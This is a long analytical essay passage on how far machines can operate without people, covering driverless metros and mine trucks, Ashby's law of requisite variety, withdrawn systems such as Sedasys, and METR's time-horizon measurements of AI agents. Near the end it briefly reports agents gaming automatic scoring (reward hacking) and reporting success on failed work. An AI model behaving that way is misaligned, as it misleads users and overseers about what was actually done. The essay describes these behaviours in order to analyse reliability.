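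Speed makes obstacles harder to avoid, too. A metro train at 80 km/h can stop in about 250 metres, while an express at 200 km/h needs about 2 km. An automated express would have to detect a person 2 km away and predict whether they were about to step onto the rails. Human drivers can't do this either, so on a fast line a driver is probably most useful after something goes wrong, when they can report it, protect the train and look after passengers until help arrives.

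The benefits are also smaller on rural lines. On Line 1, automation was due to cut the interval between trains from 105 seconds to 85, a large gain on a line with 725,000 passengers a day. A rural line with one train an hour gains nothing from shorter intervals and would have far fewer passengers to share the cost of the barriers.

Long distances alone do not rule out driverless trains. The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless ore trains on its own railway through the Pilbara, a region of Western Australia. Few people live near the line, and there are no passengers to evacuate. MQ World counted three derailments in about a year from June 2023. Nobody was hurt, and none was linked to the lack of a driver, though the rail safety regulator was still investigating the latest.

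### Haul trucks

Driverless mine trucks share roads with excavators, water carts and maintenance crews, so a mine can't close them off the way platform doors close off trains. But it can keep the public out. Every vehicle belongs to the company or a contractor, and staffed vehicles carry equipment that reports their position. A central system gives each driverless truck a path and keeps others off it. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision of equipment in autonomous function* (2025) lists the mine's layout, the separation of people from vehicles, and sensors on the trucks among the critical controls against collisions.

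Mine roads change constantly as the digging moves, which would normally keep ν high, but the company makes the changes itself and can redraw the map before a truck meets the new road. A robotaxi operator doesn't control a city's roadworks.

This works only if everybody gets the new map. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the Western Australian safety regulator WorkSafe WA, describes a night shift on which a controller directed a driverless truck to turn right at a junction that existed in the control system but had no sign or marking on the ground. The driver of a water cart coming the other way didn't know the truck's path, and the vehicles collided.

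A driverless truck can still be dangerous after a safe stop. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two trucks that stopped as they should when a trailer providing radio coverage failed. Two operators went to recover them by hand, and the trucks drove forward as they tried to climb aboard. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* reports that one driverless truck slid into another on roads made slick by rain. No workers were nearby. Western Australia's code of practice offered little on heavy rain beyond general advice about suspending work in bad weather.

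Incident reports like these can't give an accident rate. The best figure comes from the University of Queensland's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), which cites an analysis of four years of records at Jimblebar. Incidents involving haul trucks, with and without drivers, fell by more than 90% as the mine brought in automation. The analysis compares one mine with its own past, so other improvements may have contributed. But even if driverless trucks crashed just as often, there would be no driver in the cab to be hurt. MQ World reports that the most common injuries on Western Australian mine sites in 2022 came from vehicle rollovers and from falls while getting on or off a vehicle.

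Fleets have grown quickly since Komatsu sold the first commercial system in 2008. Mining Technology puts the worldwide total at 3,832 driverless haul trucks in July 2025, up from 2,080 a year earlier. China had 2,090 of them and Australia had 1,024. The number at work was probably lower, because the 2024 figure included trucks that were only ready for automation, as GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, July 2024* (2024) explains.

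The same tally came with a forecast of close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030, which already looks too low. The mining magazine Skillings reports that one supplier, EACON, had delivered more than 3,000 by August 2026, and gives a figure of more than 1,900 for another, CiDi. Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless truck in April 2026. These companies' own running totals add up to about 5,900, not counting Caterpillar, another of the biggest makers, though some of the trucks may be idle or retired.

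People still do much of the work at these mines. Controllers direct the trucks from rooms on site and in Perth, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. The regulator requires them to verify local conditions. Others drive the water carts, repair the trucks and recover those that stop. Some mines also keep a few trucks with drivers. At the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, 33 driverless trucks work separately from seven with drivers (Pitts, 2026).

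### The price of a prepared place

Engineers can therefore partly choose how much variety a machine faces. They can design it to handle more situations or limit the situations it encounters. Limiting them was enough to make driverless metros work four decades ago, with computers far weaker than a modern phone.

But every new kilometre of sealed track needs its own doors and fences, while driving software that works can run in any number of cars on any similar street. Converting Line 1 cost about €12 million per kilometre, excluding the trains. At that price, converting the 6.7 million km of road in the United States would cost about €80 trillion, roughly three times the country's annual output. Roads would need different equipment, so this is only a rough guide to scale, but it explains why carmakers work on the car instead of the road.

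The high fixed cost also favours places with heavy traffic. Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* found that ten of the almost 300 mines with automated equipment had 30% of that equipment. The machines are also useful only in places prepared for them, so a Line 1 train can't serve a street the metro doesn't reach, and a mine truck can't take its load down the public highway.

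Partial preparation can be cheap. If school buses broadcast a radio signal whenever their stop arms were out, the Waymo in Austin wouldn't have had to query a remote assistant about whether the bus was loading. At a guess of $500 each, equipping America's half a million or so school buses would cost about $250 million. But such fixes work only for hazards that someone has already listed, and nobody would have thought to put a transmitter on the cable leash that Koopman nearly drove into.

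## Cap or delay: what the five histories show

There are far more surprises on a city street than in the sky at cruising height, yet some taxis run without drivers while airliners still carry two pilots. Variety alone therefore doesn't determine how soon a machine can work without people. The table compares the five histories on variety and on six other factors that might explain the order.

| | Insulin delivery | Airliners | Driverless taxis | Driver-supervised cars | Trains and mine trucks |
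|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety met | Any meal, run or illness, all measured as one number | Little en route, much in malfunctions, weather and sick passengers | Streets of 14 mapped cities | Almost any road | Little, because operators keep the public out |
| Fallback | The pump stops; the user eats sugar or changes the tube | Two pilots; no safe stop in the air | Safe stop, then a remote assistant | The driver | Safe stop, then control room and rescue staff |
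| Time to react | Usually hours | Seconds to hours | Seconds while moving, minutes once stopped | Seconds | Seconds while moving, minutes once stopped |
| Cost of a failure | One person's health, sometimes life | Up to hundreds of lives | Usually a few people at most | Usually a few people at most | Trapped or injured passengers; in mines, mostly damaged trucks |
| Experience per year | About 39 million meals on one system | Very roughly 36 million flights | About 200 million miles (Waymo) | Probably billions of miles (Tesla) | Perhaps 20 million truck-hours |
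| Years from first demonstration to unsupervised use | 18 (2008 to 2026) | Not yet, after 112 | 25 (1995 to 2020) | Not yet, after 11 | 13 for metros (1968 to 1981) |
| What people still do | Answer alarms, manage exercise, replace equipment | Handle everything unplanned | Answer the cars' questions, recover stuck cars | Watch the road all the time | Direct traffic, help passengers, recover stopped machines |

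The experience figures are rough. The meal count comes from assuming three meals a day for each of the 35,714 CamAPS FX users in Boughton's data, and the truck-hours come from assuming 5,000 hours a year for each of 3,832 trucks. Waymo's driverless total rose from just over 220 million miles at the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), to 271 million three months later, an increase of about 50 million in a quarter. Tesla publishes no yearly total, but 1.7 million customers would drive 3.4 billion miles a year if each drove 2,000.

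The waiting times depend heavily on the starting date. Counting from Kadish's machine of the early 1960s instead of the 2008 hybrid trial would raise the insulin figure from 18 years to more than 60. "Unsupervised" is also too strong a word for insulin delivery, because the user, though no longer dosing for meals, is still on call.

Whether a system can stop safely fits the order better than variety does. Trains, mine trucks and taxis can all stop and wait for help, and all now run without a driver aboard. An insulin pump can stop too, but that protects only against low glucose. An airliner in flight can't stop. Customers' Teslas can stop but still need a supervising driver, so being able to stop safely isn't sufficient. The harm a failure can do predicts much the same order, since an airliner crash can kill hundreds of people. With five histories and seven rows, several explanations will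 fit by chance.

### What changed in each history

In the failure formula, F = (u + ν) · g · (1 − h), experience lowers u, the share of situations not yet seen. A narrower domain lowers both u and ν, the share of newly created situations. Handling unfamiliar situations better lowers g, and a better fallback raises h.

Autonomy on metros and in mines depended mostly on a narrow domain, which reduced u and ν. Control rooms and recovery staff supplied h.

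Waymo changed every term, starting with a narrow domain and remote assistants and then gaining experience quickly. Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016, and Waymo's driverless total is now about 200 times that. Under the power law for rare situations, that increase cuts u by a factor of about 14 if β is 2, but only 3 if β is 1.25. Waymo's faster openings in later cities suggest either that g has fallen or that most situations there were already familiar, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

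Tesla has the most experience of any company in the table, but its customers still have to watch the road. It removed the drivers from its taxis only after it had narrowed their domain and added a remote fallback, as Waymo had.

Airliners rely mainly on h. An autopilot that receives inconsistent data usually disconnects, so g is close to 1 in those cases and the pilots have to catch the failure. Earlier crew cuts had little to do with rare situations.

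The formula barely fits insulin delivery because it leaves out failures in familiar situations, such as high glucose after an ordinary lunch. The algorithms that made meal announcements optional mostly improved the timing of doses.

Operators took people out of the vehicle only after narrowing the conditions it operated in or building a fallback, and usually both. In none of the five histories has experience alone been enough to remove the person.

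### Ashby's law

The best theoretical argument for a cap is the law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The popular version of the law is that a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

Ashby derived it from a game played on a table. One player, who stands for the disturbances, picks a row. The other, who stands for the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they cross gives the outcome. Suppose no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that a response never has the same effect on two disturbances. With r disturbances and c responses, the second player cannot hold the number of different outcomes below r/c. Nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three outcomes. In logarithms, with V for variety and the subscripts O, D and R for outcomes, disturbances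 and responses, this becomes:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

Suppose a machine has 1,000 responses and faces a million kinds of situation, and each response gives the wanted outcome in at most one kind. Then at least 999,000 kinds go wrong. Ashby pointed out that no invention could overturn the law, because it describes how entries can fill a table, not the properties of any machine. He wrote that a regulator of fixed capacity has an absolute limit, however anyone rearranges its insides. If rare situations never run out and each needs its own response, a finite machine will always fail in some of them.

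But those failures cap autonomy only if they happen often enough. The machine does best by using its 1,000 responses on the 1,000 most common kinds. Under the power law, the remaining kinds make up 0.06% of encounters at β = 2 and about 15% at β = 1.25. Cutting that share to a tenth would take ten times as many responses at β = 2 and 10,000 times as many at β = 1.25. Ashby's law therefore gives a serious cap when the tail is very heavy, the tolerable failure rate is low and the machine cannot add responses.

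Developers can enlarge their machines, and Ashby listed a stronger regulator as one way out. Another is to lower the standard. The one that interested him most was discovering that the disturbances are less varied than they seem, as when most of a million possible street scenes call for the same driving. He also contrasted a tortoise's shell, which blocks bites and blows without identifying them, with a fencer, who has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust. Platform doors work like the shell, while self-driving cars have to work like the fencer.

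Cars seldom lack a suitable response. A car can already wait at a road worker's stop sign, but it goes wrong when it mistakes the sign for an ordinary one. Ashby covered this kind of failure too, by treating the regulator as a communication channel that can remove no more variety than the information passing through it allows. Human drivers also have a finite capacity, so Ashby's limit applies to them as well, and people tolerate the resulting errors.

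### Stopping, asking and refusing

The bound r/c holds only if no response produces the same outcome against two disturbances. In another of Ashby's tables, one response produces the wanted outcome against four of the five disturbances, and a second response produces it against the fifth. If each response can produce the same outcome against up to k disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(k·c). The machine with 1,000 responses could handle all million situations, provided each response worked in a different 1,000 of them.

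Heylighen and Joslyn conclude in *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web) that the popular form of the law does not hold in general. Their example is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements.

Stopping, asking for help and refusing a task each work for many kinds of disturbance. A driverless taxi that stops for a fallen tree can also stop for a burst water main or a carnival float. This is the main reason to doubt that an endless list of rare situations must cap autonomy, though each of these responses has limits.

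A car that can't continue should come to a safe stop, a state that SAE's standard calls a "minimal risk condition". Stanford CIS (2022), a commentary from the university's Center for Internet and Society, distinguishes what condition a car can reach from what condition people should expect it to reach. Suppose a collision with a deer destroys a car's sensors, and the car stops in a live lane because it can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. That may be the best it can do, but the driving system has still failed, because the shoulder was within reach. If the driveshaft had broken instead, stopping in the lane would be acceptable. If any stop counted as safe, every car that could brake to a halt would qualify as Level 4.

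Many cars stopping at once can also cause harm. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, stopped robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, according to Stanford CIS, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A system that treats each car separately isn't designed to free them in order.

When a machine asks for help, the helper's variety adds to its own, and Ashby's limit then applies to the two together. But a small team of assistants can answer only so many questions at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had trouble. Suspending a whole fleet is a refusal, and it protects against many kinds of disaster if someone orders it early enough.

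Refusing a task loses little when waiting does no harm. A taxi company can decline a trip in a snowstorm, but a pilot whose engine fails over the ocean has to deal with it. Refusals also have to count against autonomy, because a car that declined every trip would never crash but would be useless.

All three responses require the machine to recognize when it can't handle a situation. It no longer has to tell a million situations apart, but Koopman thinks machine-learning systems are bad at making this one distinction. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 failed to make it.

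Before the software fix, Cruise estimated that a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023). Kalra and Paddock's 100 round-the-clock test cars would cover about 22 million miles a year and might not have such a crash for years. At Waymo's current mileage, a fault that rare would cause between two and 20 crashes a year. A growing fleet finds rare faults sooner, but it also exposes more people to them before anyone fixes them.

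### Causes other than variety

A rough way to separate variety from other causes is to ask which obstacles would remain if rare situations disappeared.

Insulin would still act slowly. Ashby's game assumes that the regulator finishes responding before the disturbance takes effect. His example of a regulator that can't is a thermostat in a water bath, which cannot detect that someone is about to put in a cold flask and reacts only once the water cools. An insulin system without meal announcements has the same problem, because it gets no warning of the meal. Ashby also showed that a regulator that works only from its own errors can never be perfect, because the steadier it holds the outcome, the less information it receives. This cap rules out only perfection. Small errors can still give enough information to prevent large ones, so a fully closed loop can be good enough.

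Without rare situations, safety would be easier to prove, but regulators would still demand proof. They did so for the Trident's automatic landings, even though the system worked in a narrow domain. For airliners, the lack of proof is hard to separate from the variety of situations, because much of the missing evidence concerns unusual combinations of a sick pilot and a damaged aircraft.

A carmaker that removes the driver becomes liable for crashes, which gives it a reason to leave the driver in charge even after the software no longer needs one.

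Cost explains much of the slow spread of driverless metros. The variety of situations can't be the reason, since the older lines already have tunnels and fences and the technology for platform doors is mature. Cost can also keep people in place when employing them is cheap, as with Waymo's assistants.

Unions have probably slowed some changes, but it is unclear by how much. American pilots' unions lost the argument over flight engineers, and the research on one-pilot cruise gave EASA safety reasons to wait, whatever the unions did.

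A loss of public trust did more to end Cruise's driverless service than the rare crash that led to it.

### Sedasys and other withdrawn systems

Most systems in the table survived, so systems that their makers withdrew are a useful check. Sedasys, a machine from a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, gave patients propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during examinations of the bowel and upper digestive tract. The doctor's team chose a dose rate, and the machine monitored the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and responsiveness. It tested responsiveness by prompting the patient, with sound or vibration, to squeeze a handset.

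The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes a very narrow operating domain. The machine was only for two procedures, on adults who were healthy or had mild disease, at no more than moderate sedation. The machine also had a safe stop that cut off the drug if the patient stopped breathing or had dangerously low oxygen, and a clinician had to restart the drug.

For other serious alarms, such as low blood pressure, Sedasys alerted the physician and left the drug running. Low blood pressure can come from a reflex reaction, in which case reducing the drug may be the wrong treatment. Even in this small domain, stopping the drug wasn't always the right response, and the designers left the harder choices to a person.

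The FDA approved Sedasys in 2013, four years after its advisory panel recommended it, and the machine went on sale in October 2014. By March 2016 it had failed, and only a handful of American hospitals had bought it. *Case study*, from the US government's centre for science and engineering statistics (NCSES), gives lack of demand as the root cause. Anaesthesiologists had campaigned against the machine, its approval covered few procedures, and it could lower the dose by itself but not raise it. Doctors and patients had also come to expect deeper sedation than it could give.

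Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) puts the cost of sedation at $150 to $200 per procedure with Sedasys and $2,000 without it. But the FDA's summary lists another ordinary option, in which a nurse gives different drugs under the direction of the doctor doing the examination, so hospitals that already worked this way had no anaesthesiologist's fee to save.

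Sedasys met at least one situation its makers hadn't planned for. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, an entry in the journalists' consortium's medical device database, records a 2015 recall because disinfecting methods not in the instructions had degraded the control unit's plastic. The sources on Sedasys's withdrawal from the market don't attribute it to this materials failure. In AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, the company said it wanted to concentrate on its other devices.

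Level 3 cars followed a similar path. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its eyes-off system from this year's revised 7 Series, and that Joachim Post, the company's head of research and development, said demand was too low to make the technology profitable. It adds that options priced at €6,000 to €7,000 disappointed buyers because they were of limited use and regularly switched themselves off. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes Mercedes's withdrawal of Drive Pilot partly to changes among suppliers. Mercedes is still working on automation, and WardsAuto reports that it is moving its engineers to a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and to a Level 4 robotaxi, which is on trial in Abu Dhabi.

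Variety contributed indirectly to these failures. It limited Sedasys and the Level 3 cars to conditions narrow enough to be safe, and those conditions didn't provide enough work to pay for the machines. Conditional autonomy can therefore succeed technically and still fail as a product. Metro lines also operate in narrow conditions, but they carry hundreds of thousands of passengers a day, which is enough to pay for the automation.

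### How much five cases can show

The five histories are all famous, which biases the sample in two directions. A project that failed in the laboratory because of rare situations would probably never have gone on sale, and few people would have heard of it, so the sample may contain too few caps. It may also contain too many long delays, because people write about automation that took surprisingly long. Automatic lifts and telephone exchanges replaced their operators long ago and no longer attract attention.

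Five histories are also a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of tasks and none had a cap, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that caps affect fewer than about 45% of tasks. Driverless taxis and supervised cars do the same job on many of the same streets, so counting them as one case is fairer. That leaves four independent cases and raises the figure to about 53%.

The histories are also unfinished, and none includes the measurement that would reveal a cap, which is a failure rate tracked for years with the domain, the fallback and the definition of failure unchanged. Four decades of driverless metros and Waymo's low injury rate are good evidence that conditional autonomy can work. The evidence that a safe stop matters more than the number of situations a machine can recognise is weaker, because the severity of failures explains the order almost as well. No machine in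 the table has done a varied task everywhere without human help, so whether one can is still an open question. Nobody has let an airliner fly passengers without a pilot, so we can't tell whether rare situations would keep its failure rate too high.

If Tesla lets owners stop watching the road in 2027, as its head of AI expects, and crashes stay rare across a wide range of driving conditions, that would be the best evidence yet against a cap on autonomy in cars. Another missed date would be much weaker evidence for a cap, because Tesla has missed many dates for other reasons, including the limits of the hardware it had already sold.

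## AI agents: how long and how reliably they work unaided

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has estimated how long a task each leading model can complete, for models going back to 2019. None of the five histories includes a failure rate measured the same way for years, but METR's estimates come closer to one, although it has changed its tasks and calculations along the way. No maker of self-driving cars has published such a long series for its software.

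An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, inside a program called a scaffold that gives it tools to act with, such as a command line, a code editor or a web browser. The model reads the task and chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. This continues until the model declares the task finished, stops to ask a question or runs out of time. Developers and users decide how often a person intervenes, so an agent's autonomy, like a car's, is partly a design choice.

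### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates time horizons using more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful professionals' times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times.

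An agent then attempts each task six times. METR plots its success against the length of the tasks and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^s)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, H is the 50% horizon and s sets how steeply success falls. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, H was 137 minutes and s was about 0.8. The curve therefore predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at about 89% of ten-minute tasks and 27% of eight-hour ones.

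The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A long list of small jobs does not count as a long task, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are still a one-hour task. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task when each repair exposes another fault.

The people METR times also know nothing about the project beforehand. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who might need two hours for something a regular team member does much faster. A two-hour horizon therefore represents less work than an experienced employee does in two hours.

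### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model METR had tested, with a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes by the end of the year, a figure a METR researcher discusses in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year, compared with slightly more than threefold under the older trend.

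Their report's title ends with "and are getting harder to measure". Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, little evidence remains of where its success curve crosses 50%. This was already a problem in February 2026, when METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March it corrected a calculation error, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there are few very long tasks and that more of their human times are guesses. METR (2026) reported that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' much less. In May it began warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had.

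Between February and November, the longest horizon rose from 12 hours, on the corrected estimate, to 27. That is little more than one doubling in nine months, whereas a doubling every 3.6 months would have raised it nearly sixfold. Growth may have slowed, or the 12-hour figure, which came from the older tasks, may have been too high. The two estimates are too uncertain to show which.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human time for each task, which METR treats as exact although it often rests on a few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, and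 a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. METR also leaves people who failed a task out of its average. Counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the times of those who succeeded suggest.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also change the doubling time.

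In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether a minute of human time means the same thing along the whole scale. He analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest improvement, but needs a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through the flat range before 2025, so their recent growth took place on the harder part of the scale.

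### Horizons at 80% success

Most jobs require success more than half the time, so METR also reports horizons at 80% success. Kwa and colleagues found these to be roughly five times shorter than horizons at 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, lists the figures for the two OpenAI models below side by side.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
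| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 50 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

In seven months, the 50% horizon tripled and the 80% horizon rose by about a third. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and METR says the two trends have been very similar over the longer run. If the ratio between the two horizons is still between 5 and 11 for the newest models, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of two and a half to six hours.

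Even an 80% success rate is less than one nine (90%). METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and it is hard to time people accurately on those. GPT-5's fitted curve gives a horizon of about 9 minutes at 90% and 30 seconds at 99%, so each further nine makes the task about 17 times shorter. Fithian's result is a reason to distrust these estimates. If 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for a model as 30-minute ones, shortening a task within that range hardly makes the agent more reliable. In that case, agents must fail on short tasks for reasons other than length, such as an unfamiliar tool or a misread instruction.

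### Success on real work

Companies that build AI models give agents a lot of real work and record the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents completed tasks without anyone stepping in when its researchers gave them work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results for tasks of two lengths, again measured by how long they would take a person. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates, made by fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two figures.

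| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. The implied 80% horizon hardly changed, as in METR's figures for 2025. Two points are too few to determine a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, so the last row is the least reliable.

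OpenAI's averages also cover very different kinds of work. In Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. The mix of tasks changed during the year, and that alone can raise the average. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring rose from 20% of the tasks to 40%, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% with no change in the agents. Tesla's record improves in the same way when drivers learn where its software fails and switch it off beforehand.

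The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. An AI agent judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those the agent was unsure about. If the excluded tasks failed more often than the rest, which seems likely, the published success rates are too high.

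Some critics conclude from such data that the benchmark trends are wrong. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. The horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table, so it looks sound. But the 26.7 hours is reconstructed from an index of benchmark scores, and METR's own tests found a horizon of about that length at 50% success, not 80%. OpenAI's horizon is perhaps 10 to 30 times shorter than the two and a half to six hours estimated above.

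The gap is still large, and METR had given several reasons to expect one. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that agents did much worse on messier tasks. METR later found that agents' success dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests, since code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. None of METR's tasks involves a conversation with a person. Some of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated may also have been impossible for anyone, such as making an unpromising idea work.

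Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises, which is closer to Level 2 than to Level 4 on SAE's scale for cars. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure, which is a reason to treat it as approximate. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair.

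Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so users' growing trust was probably part of the cause. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had moved from approving every step to watching for trouble, a job Bainbridge thought people do badly.

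Agents do worse on work that is less like programming. The *Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architecture, video animation and game design. When it appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced work that a client would accept on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is out of date. But the best models at the time already had horizons of more than two hours on METR's software tasks, which shows how much results can differ between fields. METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

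In a newer test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on ordinary office tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. All six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two best models available in November 2026, which lead Epoch's index of capabilities. One small institute's standard may be unusually high.

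### Repeating a success

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent reliably does half the tasks or that it does each task half the time. The first kind of agent is more useful, because users can learn which tasks to delegate. METR found a mixture of the two patterns in GPT-5's repeated attempts at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest.

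On the tasks with mixed results, a user who can recognise a correct answer could easily get more successes by running the agent several times and keeping a version that passes the tests. GPT-5 would then complete up to two-thirds of all the tasks instead of half. Repetition doesn't help with the remaining third, on which the agent always fails. Without a test, the extra attempts only give the user more answers to choose between.

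"Every time" here means six times out of six. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its attempts would do that more than half the time, so a perfect score doesn't show that an agent is even 90% reliable. With 95% confidence, it rules out only success rates below about 61%. Showing 99.9% reliability with the same confidence would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure, as it would for an automatic landing system. Running that many tests is much easier with software than with an aircraft, but repeating one task 3,000 times doesn't show how the agent will handle an unfamiliar one.

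Because failures cluster in certain tasks, agents also complete long tasks more often than their success rate on short ones would suggest. GPT-5 had an 80% chance of completing a 25-minute task. An eight-hour task contains about 19 such stretches, and if each had an independent 20% chance of ruining the whole task, GPT-5 would finish about 1% of the time. The fitted curve gives 27%. Either the agent corrects many of its own mistakes, or some long tasks suit it throughout and others don't. METR's repeated runs are evidence for the second explanation.

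In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton try to measure reliability separately from average success. They look at whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes in the conditions, whether its stated confidence matches its success, and how much harm its failures do. They tested 14 models, all from early 2026 or before, on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This fits the slow growth of the 80% horizons, though the two measures differ, since an agent that fails every time can be perfectly consistent.

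### Noticing a mistake

An agent that fails but reports success can do more damage than one that fails openly and wastes some of its user's time, because nobody checks the work again. METR has to guard against this in its own tests, where agents sometimes pass the automatic scoring without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the records with software and by hand, and several people review each suspicious run before it counts. An ordinary user who delegates a dozen tasks a day will rarely check that carefully.

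Automatic checks help most where the answer is either right or wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal versions that a computer can check. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The model had not flagged the faulty argument, and other work had come to depend on it, but readers can find a sign error in a proof and agree that it is an error.

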